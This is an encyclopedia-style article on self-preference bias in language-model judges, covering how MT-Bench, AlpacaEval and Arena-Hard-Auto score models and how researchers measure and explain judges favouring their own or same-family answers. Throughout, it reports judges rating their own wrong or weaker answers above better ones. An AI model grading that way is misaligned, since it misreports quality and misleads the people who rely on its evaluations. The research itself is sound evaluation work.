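# Self-preference in benchmarks and leaderboards judged by language models

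## How a benchmark graded by a language model produces a ranking

Self-preference is a language model's tendency, when grading, to rate its own answers higher than their quality warrants. It became a practical concern in 2023, when researchers began using language models to grade other models' answers and publishing the results as benchmarks and leaderboards. A benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a rule for scoring the answers, and a leaderboard lists models in order of score. The judge model grades the answers of the candidate models, which are the models under test. Many of these benchmarks compare each candidate's answers with those of the same baseline model. If the judge favours its own answers, or those of other models from its developer (family bias), this affects the scores and can change the ranking.

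A few lines of code can grade a traditional benchmark such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, because each question has one right answer. Code can't grade a travel blog post this way, so a language model does it instead. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) pointed out that older automatic measures, which compare an answer with a reference text, also fail on open questions. They argued that tests with fixed answers barely measure what users value in a chat assistant. LLaMA-13B, a raw language model, scored 47.0 on MMLU, and Vicuna-13B, the same model after training on conversations, scored 52.1. On MT-Bench, which is graded by a language model, they scored 2.61 and 6.39 out of 10.

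Human graders could do the work, but they are slower and more expensive. According to AlpacaEval's own documentation on PyPI, crowd workers took about ten hours to make 1,000 comparisons for AlpacaEval, another benchmark graded by a language model, at a cost of $300. GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model in 2023, did the same job in 24 minutes for $13.60.

### From a prompt to a verdict

Benchmarks judged by language models share one basic pipeline. The maintainers choose the prompts, and each candidate model answers all of them. A script inserts a prompt and one or two answers into a template, called the judge prompt, which contains the grading criteria and the format for the verdict. The judge typically writes a short assessment followed by a verdict. The script extracts the verdict, and a formula combines hundreds or thousands of verdicts into one score per model.

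In pairwise comparison, the judge sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one or declares a tie. In single-answer grading, it sees one answer and scores it on a fixed scale. Comparing every pair of n models takes n(n − 1)/2 pairings, or 15 for six models and 1,225 for fifty. Comparing each model only with a fixed baseline avoids that growth, and single-answer grading takes less computation still. But according to Zheng and colleagues, single-answer grading may miss subtle differences between two models that pairwise comparison picks up, and its absolute scores are likely to change more than pairwise verdicts when the judge changes.

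The order of the answers also affects a pairwise judge's verdict. When Zheng and colleagues showed GPT-4 pairs of very similar answers in both orders, it gave the same verdict in only 65% of cases, and an early Claude model from Anthropic did so in 24%. Benchmark designers address this by running both orders or randomizing the order. This corrects only for order, so a judge that favors its own phrasing will still favor it in either position.

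### Three designs

MT-Bench, from Zheng and colleagues, has 80 questions, ten in each of eight categories, from writing and roleplay to coding and mathematics. Every question has two turns. In one question, the model has to write a blog post about a trip to Hawaii, then rewrite it so that each sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each turn out of 10, using a prompt that lists helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail as factors to consider. A model's score is the average over the 160 turns. GPT-4 itself scored 8.99, and its predecessor GPT-3.5 scored 7.94.

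GPT-4, acting as the judge, often graded math answers incorrectly. With the default prompt, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, sometimes on problems it could solve when asked separately. Failures fell to 3 of 20 when GPT-4 first solved each problem itself and its solution was added to the judge prompt as the reference answer.

AlpacaEval 2.0 works by pairwise comparison. Its 805 instructions resemble what people typed into the web demo of Alpaca, an early chat model from Stanford. The baseline is a preview version of GPT-4 Turbo, and GPT-4 Turbo is also the judge. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, define the score as a win rate:

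winrate(m, b) = 100 · E_x [ f(z_m, z_b, x) ]

Here x is an instruction, z_m and z_b are the answers of the candidate m and the baseline b, f is the probability that the judge prefers the candidate's answer, and E_x is the average over all instructions. The software calculates f from the probabilities the judge assigns to its possible verdicts, so a less certain verdict counts for less. For example, preferences of 0.9 on one instruction and 0.3 on another average to a win rate of 60%. The leaderboard now shows a length-controlled win rate by default, which estimates what the win rate would be if both models wrote equally long answers.

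AlpacaEval 2.0 uses GPT-4 Turbo as both judge and baseline. The baseline scores exactly 50% against itself regardless of how the judge grades, so self-preference cannot raise GPT-4 Turbo's own score. It would instead lower the win rates of other models, most of all those whose answers least resemble GPT-4 Turbo's.

Arena-Hard-Auto takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) sorted 200,000 user prompts into about 4,000 topics. They had GPT-4-Turbo check each prompt for seven qualities, such as specificity and domain knowledge, then drew two prompts from each of 250 high-scoring topics, for a total of 500. The same model later acts as judge. In *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, the post that launched the benchmark,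 Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024) conceded that using a language model to select the prompts could introduce a bias.

GPT-4-Turbo, the judge, compares each candidate's answers with those of GPT-4-0314, an older version of GPT-4, on all 500 prompts. It judges each pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per candidate. The prompt tells the judge to write its own answer before looking for mistakes in the other two, so here too the judge's own work serves as a standard for the candidates' answers. The verdict has five levels, from a significant win for one side through a tie to a significant win for the other, and a significant loss lowers a candidate's score more than a narrow one.

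### From verdicts to strengths

To turn the verdicts into scores, Arena-Hard-Auto uses the Bradley-Terry model, a logistic model from 1952 that gives each competitor one strength. If model i has strength β_i and model j has strength β_j, then

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β_i − β_j)))

Two models of equal strength each have a 50% chance of winning, and a model that leads by 1 has a 73% chance. Logistic regression finds the strengths that make the observed wins and losses most probable. Only differences between strengths affect these probabilities, so one model's strength can be set to zero.

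Three models from the April 2024 launch leaderboard serve as an example. Li and colleagues report each model's score as its win rate p against the baseline, so its strength is ln(p / (1 − p)).

| Model | Win rate against the baseline | Strength β |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 82.6% | 1.56 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 60.4% | 0.42 |
| GPT-4-0314 (baseline) | 50.0% | 0 |

GPT-4 Turbo's strength is 1.14 higher than Claude 3 Opus's, which predicts that it would win 76% of direct comparisons between them. Arena-Hard-Auto never compares the two directly, so the prediction is based on one judge's verdicts on how each did against GPT-4-0314. Because every candidate is compared only with this baseline, a higher win rate always gives a higher strength, and ranking by strength produces the same order as ranking by win rate. If the judge favours one candidate, there are therefore no comparisons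 with other opponents to dilute the effect on the ranking.

The leaderboard adds a 95% confidence interval to each score, computed by bootstrapping. This means drawing a new sample from the existing verdicts, with repeats allowed, refitting the model, and repeating the process 100 times. The interval runs from 57.1 to 62.8 for Claude 3 Opus and from 80.8 to 84.2 for GPT-4 Turbo. The intervals show how much the scores would vary with a different draw of verdicts. They don't measure the judge's bias, because every resample uses verdicts from the same judge, and a consistent bias of five points would be present in all 100.

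### Checks against human votes

Maintainers justify the use of a judge by comparing it with people, either verdict by verdict or ranking by ranking.

To compare GPT-4's verdicts with human ones, Zheng and colleagues had 58 people, mostly graduate students, vote on six models' answers to the MT-Bench questions, which yielded about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 agreed with a human in 85% of cases, and two humans agreed with each other in 81%. These figures made model judges credible, but they leave out ties and verdicts that changed with the order of the answers. Leaving those out removes more than a third of the votes between GPT-4 and humans. With them included, agreement drops to 66% between GPT-4 and a human and 63% between two humans, where guessing would give 33%.

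A machine can agree with people more often than people agree with each other because individual voters have quirks. A judge that tends towards the majority view will match a randomly drawn voter more often than another voter will. AlpacaEval's first GPT-4 judge also had this advantage. It matched the majority of human annotators in 69.2% of cases, while a single annotator did so in 65.7%. But near-human agreement on single verdicts doesn't guarantee a sensible ranking. In the same table on PyPI, a rule that always picks the longer answer reaches 62.2% agreement, yet its ranking of models has a correlation of only 0.27 with the human ranking.

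Rankings are usually compared with the human-judged rankings of Chatbot Arena using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two lists have the same order and 0 when they are unrelated. Dubois and colleagues measured correlations of 0.94 for AlpacaEval 2.0 and 0.98 for its length-controlled version, over 38 models. Li and colleagues got 0.92 for the same length-controlled version, using 20 of the strongest models of April 2024. Both figures can be right, because models that vary widely in strength are probably easier to rank than close rivals. A correlation is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which models were included.

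Li and colleagues also distrust the statistic because it ignores uncertainty, so they proposed a measure called confidence agreement. A pair of models scores 0 if either ranking cannot separate them with confidence. Otherwise, the pair scores +1 if both rankings put the models in the same order and −1 if they do not. Separability is the share of pairs whose confidence intervals do not overlap.

| Benchmark | Rank correlation with Chatbot Arena | Confidence agreement | Separability |
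|---|---|---|---|
| Arena-Hard-Auto | 93.2% | 90.9% | 87.4% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled | 91.9% | 82.5% | 83.2% |
| MT-Bench | 89.9% | 26.6% | 22.6% |

The three benchmarks score nearly the same on rank correlation. MT-Bench scores far lower on the stricter measure because it leaves most pairs of strong models within each other's margin of error. This comparison comes from the Arena-Hard paper, which introduced both the stricter measure and the Arena-Hard benchmark.

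None of these statistics is designed to detect a bias towards a few models. Agreement measures how often the judge and humans make the same choice, but not which models benefit when they differ. Suppose six models are compared, with equally many votes on each of the 15 pairs, so that every model takes part in a third of all comparisons. If the judge turns a tenth of one model's comparisons from losses into wins, that model's average win rate rises by 10 points, while overall agreement with humans falls by at most 3.3 points. Easy pairs hide the bias further by raising overall agreement. In the MT-Bench study, agreement ranged from 70% for closely matched models, where a bias can decide the ranking, to nearly 100% for lopsided pairs. GPT-4 agreed with humans 85% of the time in the same study, yet gave itself a win rate about 10% higher than humans did, although the authors thought they had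 too little data to establish a bias.

Rank correlation can also stay high when the wrong model ranks first. If the sixth of 20 models moves up to first place and the five above it each drop one place, the Spearman correlation between the old and new rankings is still 0.977, higher than any figure in the table above.

A mild version of this appeared in Arena-Hard-Auto. Its ranking had a 96.7% correlation with Chatbot Arena's ranking for hard English prompts. Li and colleagues then looked at two model families separately. They found that with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, five OpenAI models ranked on average 0.6 places higher than human voters had placed them, and four Claude models ranked 0.8 places lower. This is weak evidence of family bias, since it comes from nine models and shifts of at most two places, but the overall correlation did not show the pattern.

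Human votes are also an imperfect basis for comparison. Dubois and colleagues call Chatbot Arena a silver standard, because internet users may judge an answer by its surface features rather than its factual accuracy. A stylistic bias shared by the judge and the voters raises the agreement between them.

### Judged benchmarks in 2026

Most of the figures above, and much of the original leaderboards, concern models that have since been replaced. According to *What is AlpacaEval?*, a glossary entry by the software vendor Klu, AlpacaEval's public leaderboard was last updated on 27 December 2024 and has no models from 2025 or 2026. Its judge is still GPT-4 Turbo. Klu adds that the software gained an option to use GPT-4.1 as judge in August 2025, but the results are not comparable to the published ones. Two catalogues of open-source code are consistent with this account. Ecosyste.ms listed the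 December date as the latest change when it checked in March 2025, and OpenTrain, as of 2 August 2026, listed the latest change as early August 2025. People can still run AlpacaEval on a new model, but the leaderboard would only let them compare it with models from 2024 or earlier.

The first version of Arena-Hard-Auto is in a similar state. The copy of its data on Stanford AIMS Lab's *Arena-Hard-Auto* page covers 72 models, and the top two are o1-mini and o1-preview, which OpenAI released in September 2024. The benchmark's maintainers released version 2.0 in April 2025, with new prompts and with GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 as judges. OpenAI's HealthBench, released in May 2025, instead uses checklist scoring, in which GPT-4.1 marks each criterion on a list written by physicians as met or unmet.

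Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena and then LMArena, is still active as the human reference. Its operators have published its leaderboards' ranking code as *Arena-Rank*, which includes a reweighting step for models with fewer votes. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* for October 2026 lists additions such as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. It also records that the site's leaderboard for agents uses a language model to judge whether a failed computer command was the agent's own mistake.

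## Telling self-preference apart from better answers

A judge model that picks its own answer in 70% of comparisons may be biased, or its answers may be better 70% of the time. Researchers cannot tell which from its verdicts alone, so to measure self-preference they also need separate evidence of answer quality. They have used human votes, human scores, other judge models and questions with checkable answers. For the same verdicts, the estimated bias can be near zero with one of these measures and very large with another.

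An invented example shows how the measures differ. A judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions and declares no ties. Human voters prefer the judge's answer on 60 questions and the rival's on 40.

| | Judge picks its own answer | Judge picks the rival's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Humans prefer the judge's answer | 54 | 6 |
| Humans prefer the rival's answer | 20 | 20 |

### Comparing the judge with people

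The simplest measure is the win rate the judge gives itself minus the win rate humans give it. In the example, the judge gives itself 74% and humans give it 60%, so it appears to favour itself by 14 points.

This is how Zheng and colleagues, in the MT-Bench study, found an advantage of 10% for GPT-4, 25% for Claude-v1 and none for GPT-3.5. The judges also favoured some other models, and Zheng and colleagues left open whether self-preference exists. A controlled test would have required the same answer in two models' styles, and they saw no easy way to restyle an answer without changing its quality. Later papers have often dropped this caution. For example, *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) says that Zheng and colleagues interpreted the higher scores as evidence of self-bias.

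Mistakes by the human voters could produce such a gap on their own. Suppose a model's answers are better in 95 of 100 comparisons, and voters pick the worse answer at random 10% of the time. The voters give the model 86 wins on average. If the model judges the same comparisons without mistakes, it gives itself 95 wins and appears to favour itself by 9 points. An error rate of 10% is plausible, since two such voters would agree with each other 82% of the time, and pairs of humans in the MT-Bench study agreed 81% of the time when ties were left out.

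Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2025), in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, borrowed a measure from research on fairness in classifiers. They split the comparisons by the human verdict and checked how often the judge agreed on each side:

Bias = P(Y′ = 1 | S = 1, Y = 1) − P(Y′ = 1 | S = 0, Y = 1)

Y is the answer humans prefer, Y′ is the answer the judge prefers, and S is the answer the judge wrote. The first term is how often the judge agrees with humans when they prefer its answer, and the second is how often it agrees when they prefer the other one. In the example, these are 54/60 and 20/40, so the bias is 0.90 − 0.50 = 0.40.

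Unlike the win-rate comparison, this measure is not affected by errors that fall equally on both sides. A careless but impartial judge might disagree with humans 20% of the time, whoever wrote the better answer. Its score would be 0.80 − 0.80 = 0. If humans preferred its answers on 20 questions out of 100, it would pick its own answer on 16 of those 20 and on 16 of the other 80, or 32% of the time. The win-rate comparison would record the difference between 32% and 20% as a bias of 12 points.

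Wataoka and colleagues applied the formula to eight judges, using a Chatbot Arena dataset of 33,000 conversations with human votes. GPT-4 agreed with humans in 1,852 of the 1,960 cases where they preferred its answer, but in only 118 of the 278 where they preferred the other model's. The rates are 0.945 and 0.425, which gives a bias of 0.520, the highest of the eight. Vicuna-13b and Koala-13b also showed a clear bias. Most of the others scored close to zero, and three older open models had negative scores, meaning they underrated their own answers.

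The bias looks much smaller when the same counts are expressed as win rates. GPT-4 picked its own answer in 2,012 of 2,238 comparisons, or 89.9%, and humans picked it in 87.6%. The gap is only 2.3 points because GPT-4 lost so few human votes that even a strong bias in those comparisons could hardly change its overall win rate.

GPT-4's bias score of 0.520 is also weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If voters make random mistakes in 10% of cases, a strong model that judges without error would agree with 99% of the votes for its own answers but only 32% of the votes against them, because most of the votes against them are mistakes. That would give it a bias score of 0.67. GPT-4 may well have been biased, but noisy votes can produce a score like its own for a strong model. Some of the disagreements between GPT-4 and the voters are also matters of taste. When a user asked for a list of blue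 items, GPT-4 first explained that it could not see physical objects, while GPT-3.5 just gave the list. The human voter preferred the plain list, and GPT-4 preferred its own answer.

Spiliopoulou and colleagues object that a direct comparison with human verdicts ignores consistent differences between graders, such as one being more lenient. They used single-answer grading and fitted a regression to the scores:

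S̃ = α + δ_j + β_j · S + γ_j · [own answer] + λ_F · [same family] + η_d + ε

S̃ is the score judge j gives an answer, and S is the score humans gave it. δ_j is the judge's general leniency, and β_j measures how closely its scores follow the human ones. Each bracketed term is 1 when its condition holds and 0 otherwise, so γ_j is the bonus the judge gives its own answers over others that humans rated equally. The remaining terms are a constant, an adjustment for the quality being graded, and random error. In the paper's example, β_j is 0.8 and γ_j is 0.25, so the judge gives its own answer 0.65 and another model's answer 0.40, though humans rated both at 0.5.

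Nine models each answered 596 prompts, then graded the resulting 5,364 answers. Three trained annotators also scored each answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness, and the average of their scores served as the measure of quality, S. GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored their own answers higher than human-rated quality explained. These three models also showed family bias. Claude-v2 and Claude 3 Sonnet showed almost no self-preference, and Llama 3 8B showed significant negative self-preference.

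The human scores are again the weak point. Krippendorff's alpha, a measure of agreement between annotators, averaged 0.28 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The authors attribute this to most answers getting similar scores, and note that all three annotators agreed 81% of the time. But random error in S flattens the estimated slope β_j, so the regression corrects for only part of the difference in quality, and some of the rest is counted as self-preference. This would raise the estimates for models that write better answers and lower them for models that write worse ones. It could explain GPT-4o's positive estimate and Llama 3 8B's negative one, but it doesn't easily explain the positive estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the weaker models in the set.

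### Replacing people with other models or an answer key

Human scores are expensive, so Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, used three other models instead: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini-1.5-Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The combined verdict of the three is the gold judgment. The authors' DBG score is the win rate the judge gives itself minus the win rate the gold judgment gives it:

DBG = E_x [ σ(δ + b) − σ(δ) ]

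Here δ is the difference in quality between the two answers, b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, and σ is the logistic function from the Bradley-Terry model. This is the comparison from the MT-Bench study, but with a judge panel in place of human voters.

One of their results shows why a reference is necessary. When Qwen2.5-72B judged its own answers against those of Llama-3.1-70B, it gave itself 52.3%, slightly less than the 54.5% it received in the gold judgment. Without the gold judgment, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself, because Llama gave it only 50.0% for the same answers.

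The tests used 500 prompts each from AlpacaEval, a German-English translation set and TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. On AlpacaEval, small models had far higher DBG scores than large ones. Llama-3.1-8B, in the version without chat training, scored 21.6%, and its 70B counterpart scored 0.4%. Qwen2.5-0.5B scored 41.7% and Qwen2.5-14B scored 2.1%.

A DBG score depends on the gold judges being fair. In a check on 100 prompts, they agreed with human annotators on 74, and the two groups gave the stronger model similar overall win rates, at 66% and 63%. The three gold models come from different families from the main judges under test, which avoids an obvious source of bias. They may still share preferences that people don't have, and combining their verdicts would not remove those.

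Questions with checkable answers avoid both human votes and model panels. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used competition mathematics (MATH500), MMLU and programming tasks that software tests can verify (MBPP+). Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. To measure bias, the authors kept only the questions where exactly one of the two answers was correct, and computed two ratios:

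Legitimate self-preference = own answer picked and correct / own answer picked

Harmful self-preference = own answer picked although wrong / own answer wrong and the other right

Each ratio is an average over the seven opponents. On MATH500, 96.6% of Qwen2.5-72B's choices of its own answer were legitimate. But when its answer was wrong and the other model's was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time. On MMLU, this harmful rate was 73%. The two MATH500 figures are compatible because a strong model is rarely wrong when the other model is right. For example, if a judge is right on 190 questions and wrong on 8, and picks its own answer on all 190 and on 7 of the 8, then 96% of its choices of its own answer are legitimate and its harmful rate is 88%.

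Most of a strong judge's apparent self-preference is therefore justified on these tasks. Across the eleven models, those that solved more problems also judged more accurately, with correlations between 0.71 and 0.90.

The harmful rate is harder to interpret. A model that gets a problem wrong usually does not detect its mistake and may repeat it when judging, in which case it would accept the same wrong answer from any source. The answer key shows that the verdict is wrong, but not that the judge gave it because the answer was its own.

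### Errors that have nothing to do with authorship

Roytburg and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, designed a control for this problem. They take a question where the judge's answer is worse than a reference model's answer and record how strongly the judge prefers its own. They then replace the judge's answer with one from another model that also did worse than the reference on that question, and let the same judge compare again. Only the excess counts as self-preference:

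Excess = E [ s_J(x, o_J, o_R) − s_J(x, o_K, o_R) ]

The judge's answer is o_J, the reference answer is o_R, and the substitute is o_K. The score s_J is the probability the judge gives to the first of the two answers listed, averaged over both orders. The second term is called the evaluator quality baseline because it measures how badly the judge does on hard questions when neither answer is its own.

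In the invented example, the judge picked its own answer on 20 of the 40 questions where that answer was worse, or 50%. Suppose it also picks the substitute on 18 of those 40, or 45%. With only 40 questions, the 5-point excess could easily be chance. The same judge appears to favour itself by 14 points in the win-rate comparison, by 0.40 in the error-rate comparison, and by 5 points with this control.

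Roytburg and colleagues reran several earlier studies this way, using 37,448 evaluation pairs. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own wrong answers 54.1% of the time in the rerun, which averaged probabilities instead of counting verdicts as Chen, Wei and colleagues had done. That was only 20.0 points above its rate for other models' wrong answers, so most of the preference was not specific to its own answers. Only two of the eleven judges kept a significant excess on MATH500, while seven did on MMLU.

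The paper's two headline figures, 51% and 89.6%, are easy to misread because their wording varies. According to the abstract, 51% of examples remain statistically significant, "covering 89.6% of total self-preference probability mass", which reads as if these examples contained nearly all the bias. According to a summary for lay readers, the signature of true self-preference is absent in 89.6% of reported instances, which cannot be literally true if 51% of instances still show it.

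According to the paper's conclusion, only 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeds the baseline. The 89.6% is therefore a share of the total probability that judges gave to their own worse answers. They gave about nine-tenths as much to other models' worse answers, which corresponds to 45 of the 50 points in the invented example.

The 51% is best understood as a share of tests, each covering one judge on one dataset, because a single verdict cannot be statistically significant. In the paper's results for mathematics, MMLU, programming, translation, truthfulness and news summaries, 22 of 43 such tests show a significant excess, which is also 51%. A significant excess can be small: Llama-3.1-8B picked its own faulty programs 29.6% of the time, and its excess of 1.0 point was significant.

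The control depends on finding a fair substitute. Two answers can both be worse than the reference without being equally bad, and on open-ended tasks, other models decide which answers are worse. For news summaries by GPT-4, the substitutes came from newer models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-405B. GPT-4's excess was about −18 and −23 points on the two datasets. GPT-4 may have underrated its own summaries, or the substitutes may have been better. One check on the matching was the correlation between how often judges and their substitutes beat the reference, which was 0.85. Leaving out substitutes from the judge's own family made little difference.

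The subtraction also removes any preference the judge has for a style that its own answers share with the substitutes. Whether this is a flaw depends on the purpose. In a benchmark with a fixed baseline model, a judge that overrates weak answers from all candidates equally raises all their win rates and need not change their order. It improves its own rank only by overrating its own answers more than those of other candidates, which is what the excess is meant to measure.

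The control can also change how effective a remedy appears. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges showed less harmful self-preference when they wrote out a long chain of reasoning before the verdict. Roytburg and colleagues found that this effect was less consistent. With written reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B's excess on MMLU fell from 23.3 to 9.7 points, but Qwen2.5-14B's excess on MATH500 rose from −2.8 to 18.4.

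### Whether stronger models are less biased

Chen, Wang and colleagues concluded from their DBG scores that larger models are less biased, and recommended them as judges. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models and found no clear relationship between the quality of a model's answers and its bias. Roytburg and colleagues report that larger models tend to show more self-preference. Part of this disagreement comes from how each group treats judges that cannot tell good answers from bad ones.

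A judge that guesses picks its own answers about 50% of the time, however poor they are. If the gold judgment prefers those answers only 8% of the time, the judge's DBG score is 42% without any bias. The clearest case is the smallest Qwen model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, which scored 41.7%. Roytburg and colleagues tested the same pairing, with Qwen2.5 judges of various sizes comparing their own AlpacaEval answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B.

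| Judge | DBG score | Picks its own worse answer | Excess over another model's worse answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.7% | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1% | 24.9% | 9.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.6% | 22.3% | 11.9 points |

The smallest model picked the worse answer half the time, whether it was its own or another model's, so it was guessing. The larger models made far fewer mistakes, but a larger share of those mistakes favoured their own answers. Removing the guessing therefore reverses the trend. The pattern is similar on MMLU, where the excess rises from 2.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B to 19.3 for the 72B version, and from −12.6 for Llama-3.2-3B to 23.3 for Llama-3.3-70B.

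DBG scores can also understate bias in judges whose answers nearly always win. The reasoning model QwQ-32B had a win rate of 92.4% against Llama-3.1-70B under the gold judgment and 93.0% under its own. Even if it had always picked its own answers, it could have added only 7.6 points to the gold win rate. In the DBG formula, a bias of b = 0.5 adds 12.2 points when two answers are equally good, but only 2.8 when the judge's answer wins 92.4% of the time without the bias.

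Yang and colleagues avoided both problems by using only pairs of about equal quality. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored the answers of all 20 models to 100 AlpacaEval prompts on a ten-point scale, and two answers counted as equal if their average scores were within 0.25 points of each other. Each model then judged its own answers against equally good ones, in both orders. The measure is

β = ρ − ρ_null

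where ρ is the share of pairs in which the judge picks its own answer both times. For ρ_null, the judge compares two answers by other models, one of which the authors designate as the target, and ρ_null is the share of pairs in which it picks the target both times. A judge that cannot tell answers apart gets about zero on both terms or equal values that cancel. Llama-3.2-3B, which did no better than chance even on pairs with a large gap in quality, had a β of −0.001.

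Eight models had a clearly positive β, nine had a negative one, and three were near zero. The highest was 0.307, for LongCat-Flash-Chat from the Chinese company Meituan, and the lowest was −0.229, for Claude Sonnet 4.5. LongCat picked its own answer both times in 74% of pairs, and Claude did so in 19%. Yang and colleagues also checked whether each model could recognize the better answer in 100 pairs with a gap of at least 2.5 points. The thirteen models that were right at least 80% of the time were spread across all three groups: six favoured themselves by more than 0.08, four disfavoured themselves by more than 0.08, and three were in between.

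These estimates also have weaknesses. GPT-5 and Gemini differed by 0.54 points on average when scoring the same answer, so the threshold of 0.25 is smaller than their average disagreement, although the paper reports that its main conclusions hold for thresholds from 0 to 0.75. On deliberately difficult cases, the method and human experts agreed on whether a pair was equal 79.8% of the time.

Subtracting the baseline corrects for inconsistent verdicts but, contrary to the paper's argument, does not remove general preferences for style or length. By the baseline's definition, each pair of outside answers enters twice, with each answer as the target once, and a consistent judge can pick the target only one of those times. The baseline therefore equals half the share of pairs the judge decides consistently, whatever style it prefers. A judge that prefers bullet points and also writes in them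 would still appear to favour itself.

Differences in measurement explain why the smallest models look so biased in one study and neutral in another, but they don't explain all of the variation among capable models. Llama-3.3-70B had a large positive excess on MMLU, where it favored its own wrong answers, and a β of −0.151 on open-ended prompts, where both answers were about equally good. These results could both be accurate, since a model can favor its own factual mistakes and still prefer the way other models write.

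A bias estimate also doesn't necessarily carry over to the next version of a model. DeepSeek-V3-0324 and DeepSeek-V3.2 are the same size and were equally good at recognizing the better answer, at 82%, but the earlier version had a β of 0.024 and the later one had 0.226. Anyone choosing a judge for its neutrality would have to test the exact version they plan to use, on the kind of prompts their benchmark contains.

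## Why judges favour their own text, related models and models trained on their outputs

Benchmark judges normally do not see which model wrote an answer, so a judge that still favours its own answers must be reacting to something in the text. It may recognise its own writing, find that writing more predictable than other text, or make the same mistakes when judging as it did when answering. Self-recognition would mainly distort the judge's own leaderboard score, while the other two causes would also raise the scores of models that write or reason like the judge.

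### Recognising its own writing

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether judges prefer their own text because they recognise it. They had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-7b summarise 1,000 articles from each of two news datasets, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then saw its own summary paired with one by another model or a person. In separate prompts, it had to say which summary was better and which one it had written. The score on each question is the model's average confidence in its own summary, so 0.5 means no preference on the first question and no recognition on the second.

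GPT-4 identified its own summaries with 73.5% accuracy, while Llama 2 could distinguish its summaries only from human ones. To vary this ability, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, training them further on pairs of summaries from 500 articles, labelled with who wrote each one. Accuracy rose above 90%, and self-preference increased roughly linearly with accuracy across the fine-tuned models. Training on one news dataset also had this effect on the other.

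Fine-tuning could have justified a stronger self-preference by improving the models' summaries, so the researchers compared summaries from before and after it. Judges slightly preferred the older ones. The researchers also fine-tuned the two models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels. These models showed the same linear relationship, with higher self-preference where self-recognition was higher.

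This fits the idea that recognition causes the preference, but fine-tuning also made the models more confident in their pairwise choices, which could also raise both scores. A model that leans slightly towards its own summary on both questions will score higher on both just by becoming more decisive. Panickssery and colleagues accept that their experiments cannot fully establish the cause.

The two fine-tuned models were also poor judges. Swapping the order of the summaries reversed Llama 2's preference in 89% of cases and GPT-3.5's in 58%, so much of the analysis relies on small differences in confidence. The study had no human ratings of the summaries, so it is unclear how much of the preference was unjustified. It shows that training which improves self-recognition can increase self-preference in two older models, but not that an ordinary judge prefers its own answers because it recognises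 them.

News summaries may also be an unrepresentative test of self-preference. Spiliopoulou and colleagues found that most of their judges showed more self-preference on open-ended questions than on summaries, although the summarisation data was older and some judges may have seen it in training.

### Familiar text

Wataoka and colleagues proposed an explanation that does not require recognition: judges prefer text that is familiar to them. They measured familiarity by perplexity, which is low when a model finds a text easy to predict:

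perplexity = exp( −(1/N) · Σ ln p(t_i | prompt, t_1, …, t_{i−1}) )

N is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the answer, and p is the probability the model gives each token, given the prompt and the tokens before it. If every token has a probability of one quarter, the perplexity is 4, as if the model were choosing among four equally likely tokens each time. A model's own answers tend to have low perplexity for that model, because it wrote them by choosing tokens to which it gave high probability.

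Wataoka and colleagues took pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena and calculated how much the two answers differed in perplexity for each judge. They then compared how often the judge and the human voters preferred the more predictable, lower-perplexity answer. Vicuna-7b, Vicuna-13b, Koala-13b and oasst-pythia-12b all favoured these answers more strongly than people did. For these four judges, the pattern was nearly the same whether or not the pair included the judge's own answer, which suggests that the preference depended on predictability rather than authorship.

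The researchers could not test how perplexity affected the judgements of GPT-4, which had by far the largest self-preference in their study, because they had no access to its perplexity values. They added Llama 2 and Llama 3 as stronger judges, and these models also reacted to perplexity more than people did. But the dataset contained no answers by either model, so the researchers could not check whether the models favoured their own answers beyond the effect of perplexity.

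Familiarity does not explain all of the study's results. The judge oasst-pythia-12b preferred predictable text but underrated its own answers, even though models generally find their own answers more predictable. The study also compared existing answers instead of changing the perplexity of a given answer, so the predictable answers may have had other qualities that judges like, such as plain wording or a conventional structure.

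### Stated authorship

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) removed differences in wording by having ten models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose from the same list of 200 one-sentence story elements, such as events, characters and settings. Each model chose 20 elements for a story, and did this 30 times. All ten models then rated the 300 selections on a seven-point scale for originality, coherence and two other qualities. A simple classifier could still identify which model had made a selection in 50.7% of cases, compared with 10% for guessing.

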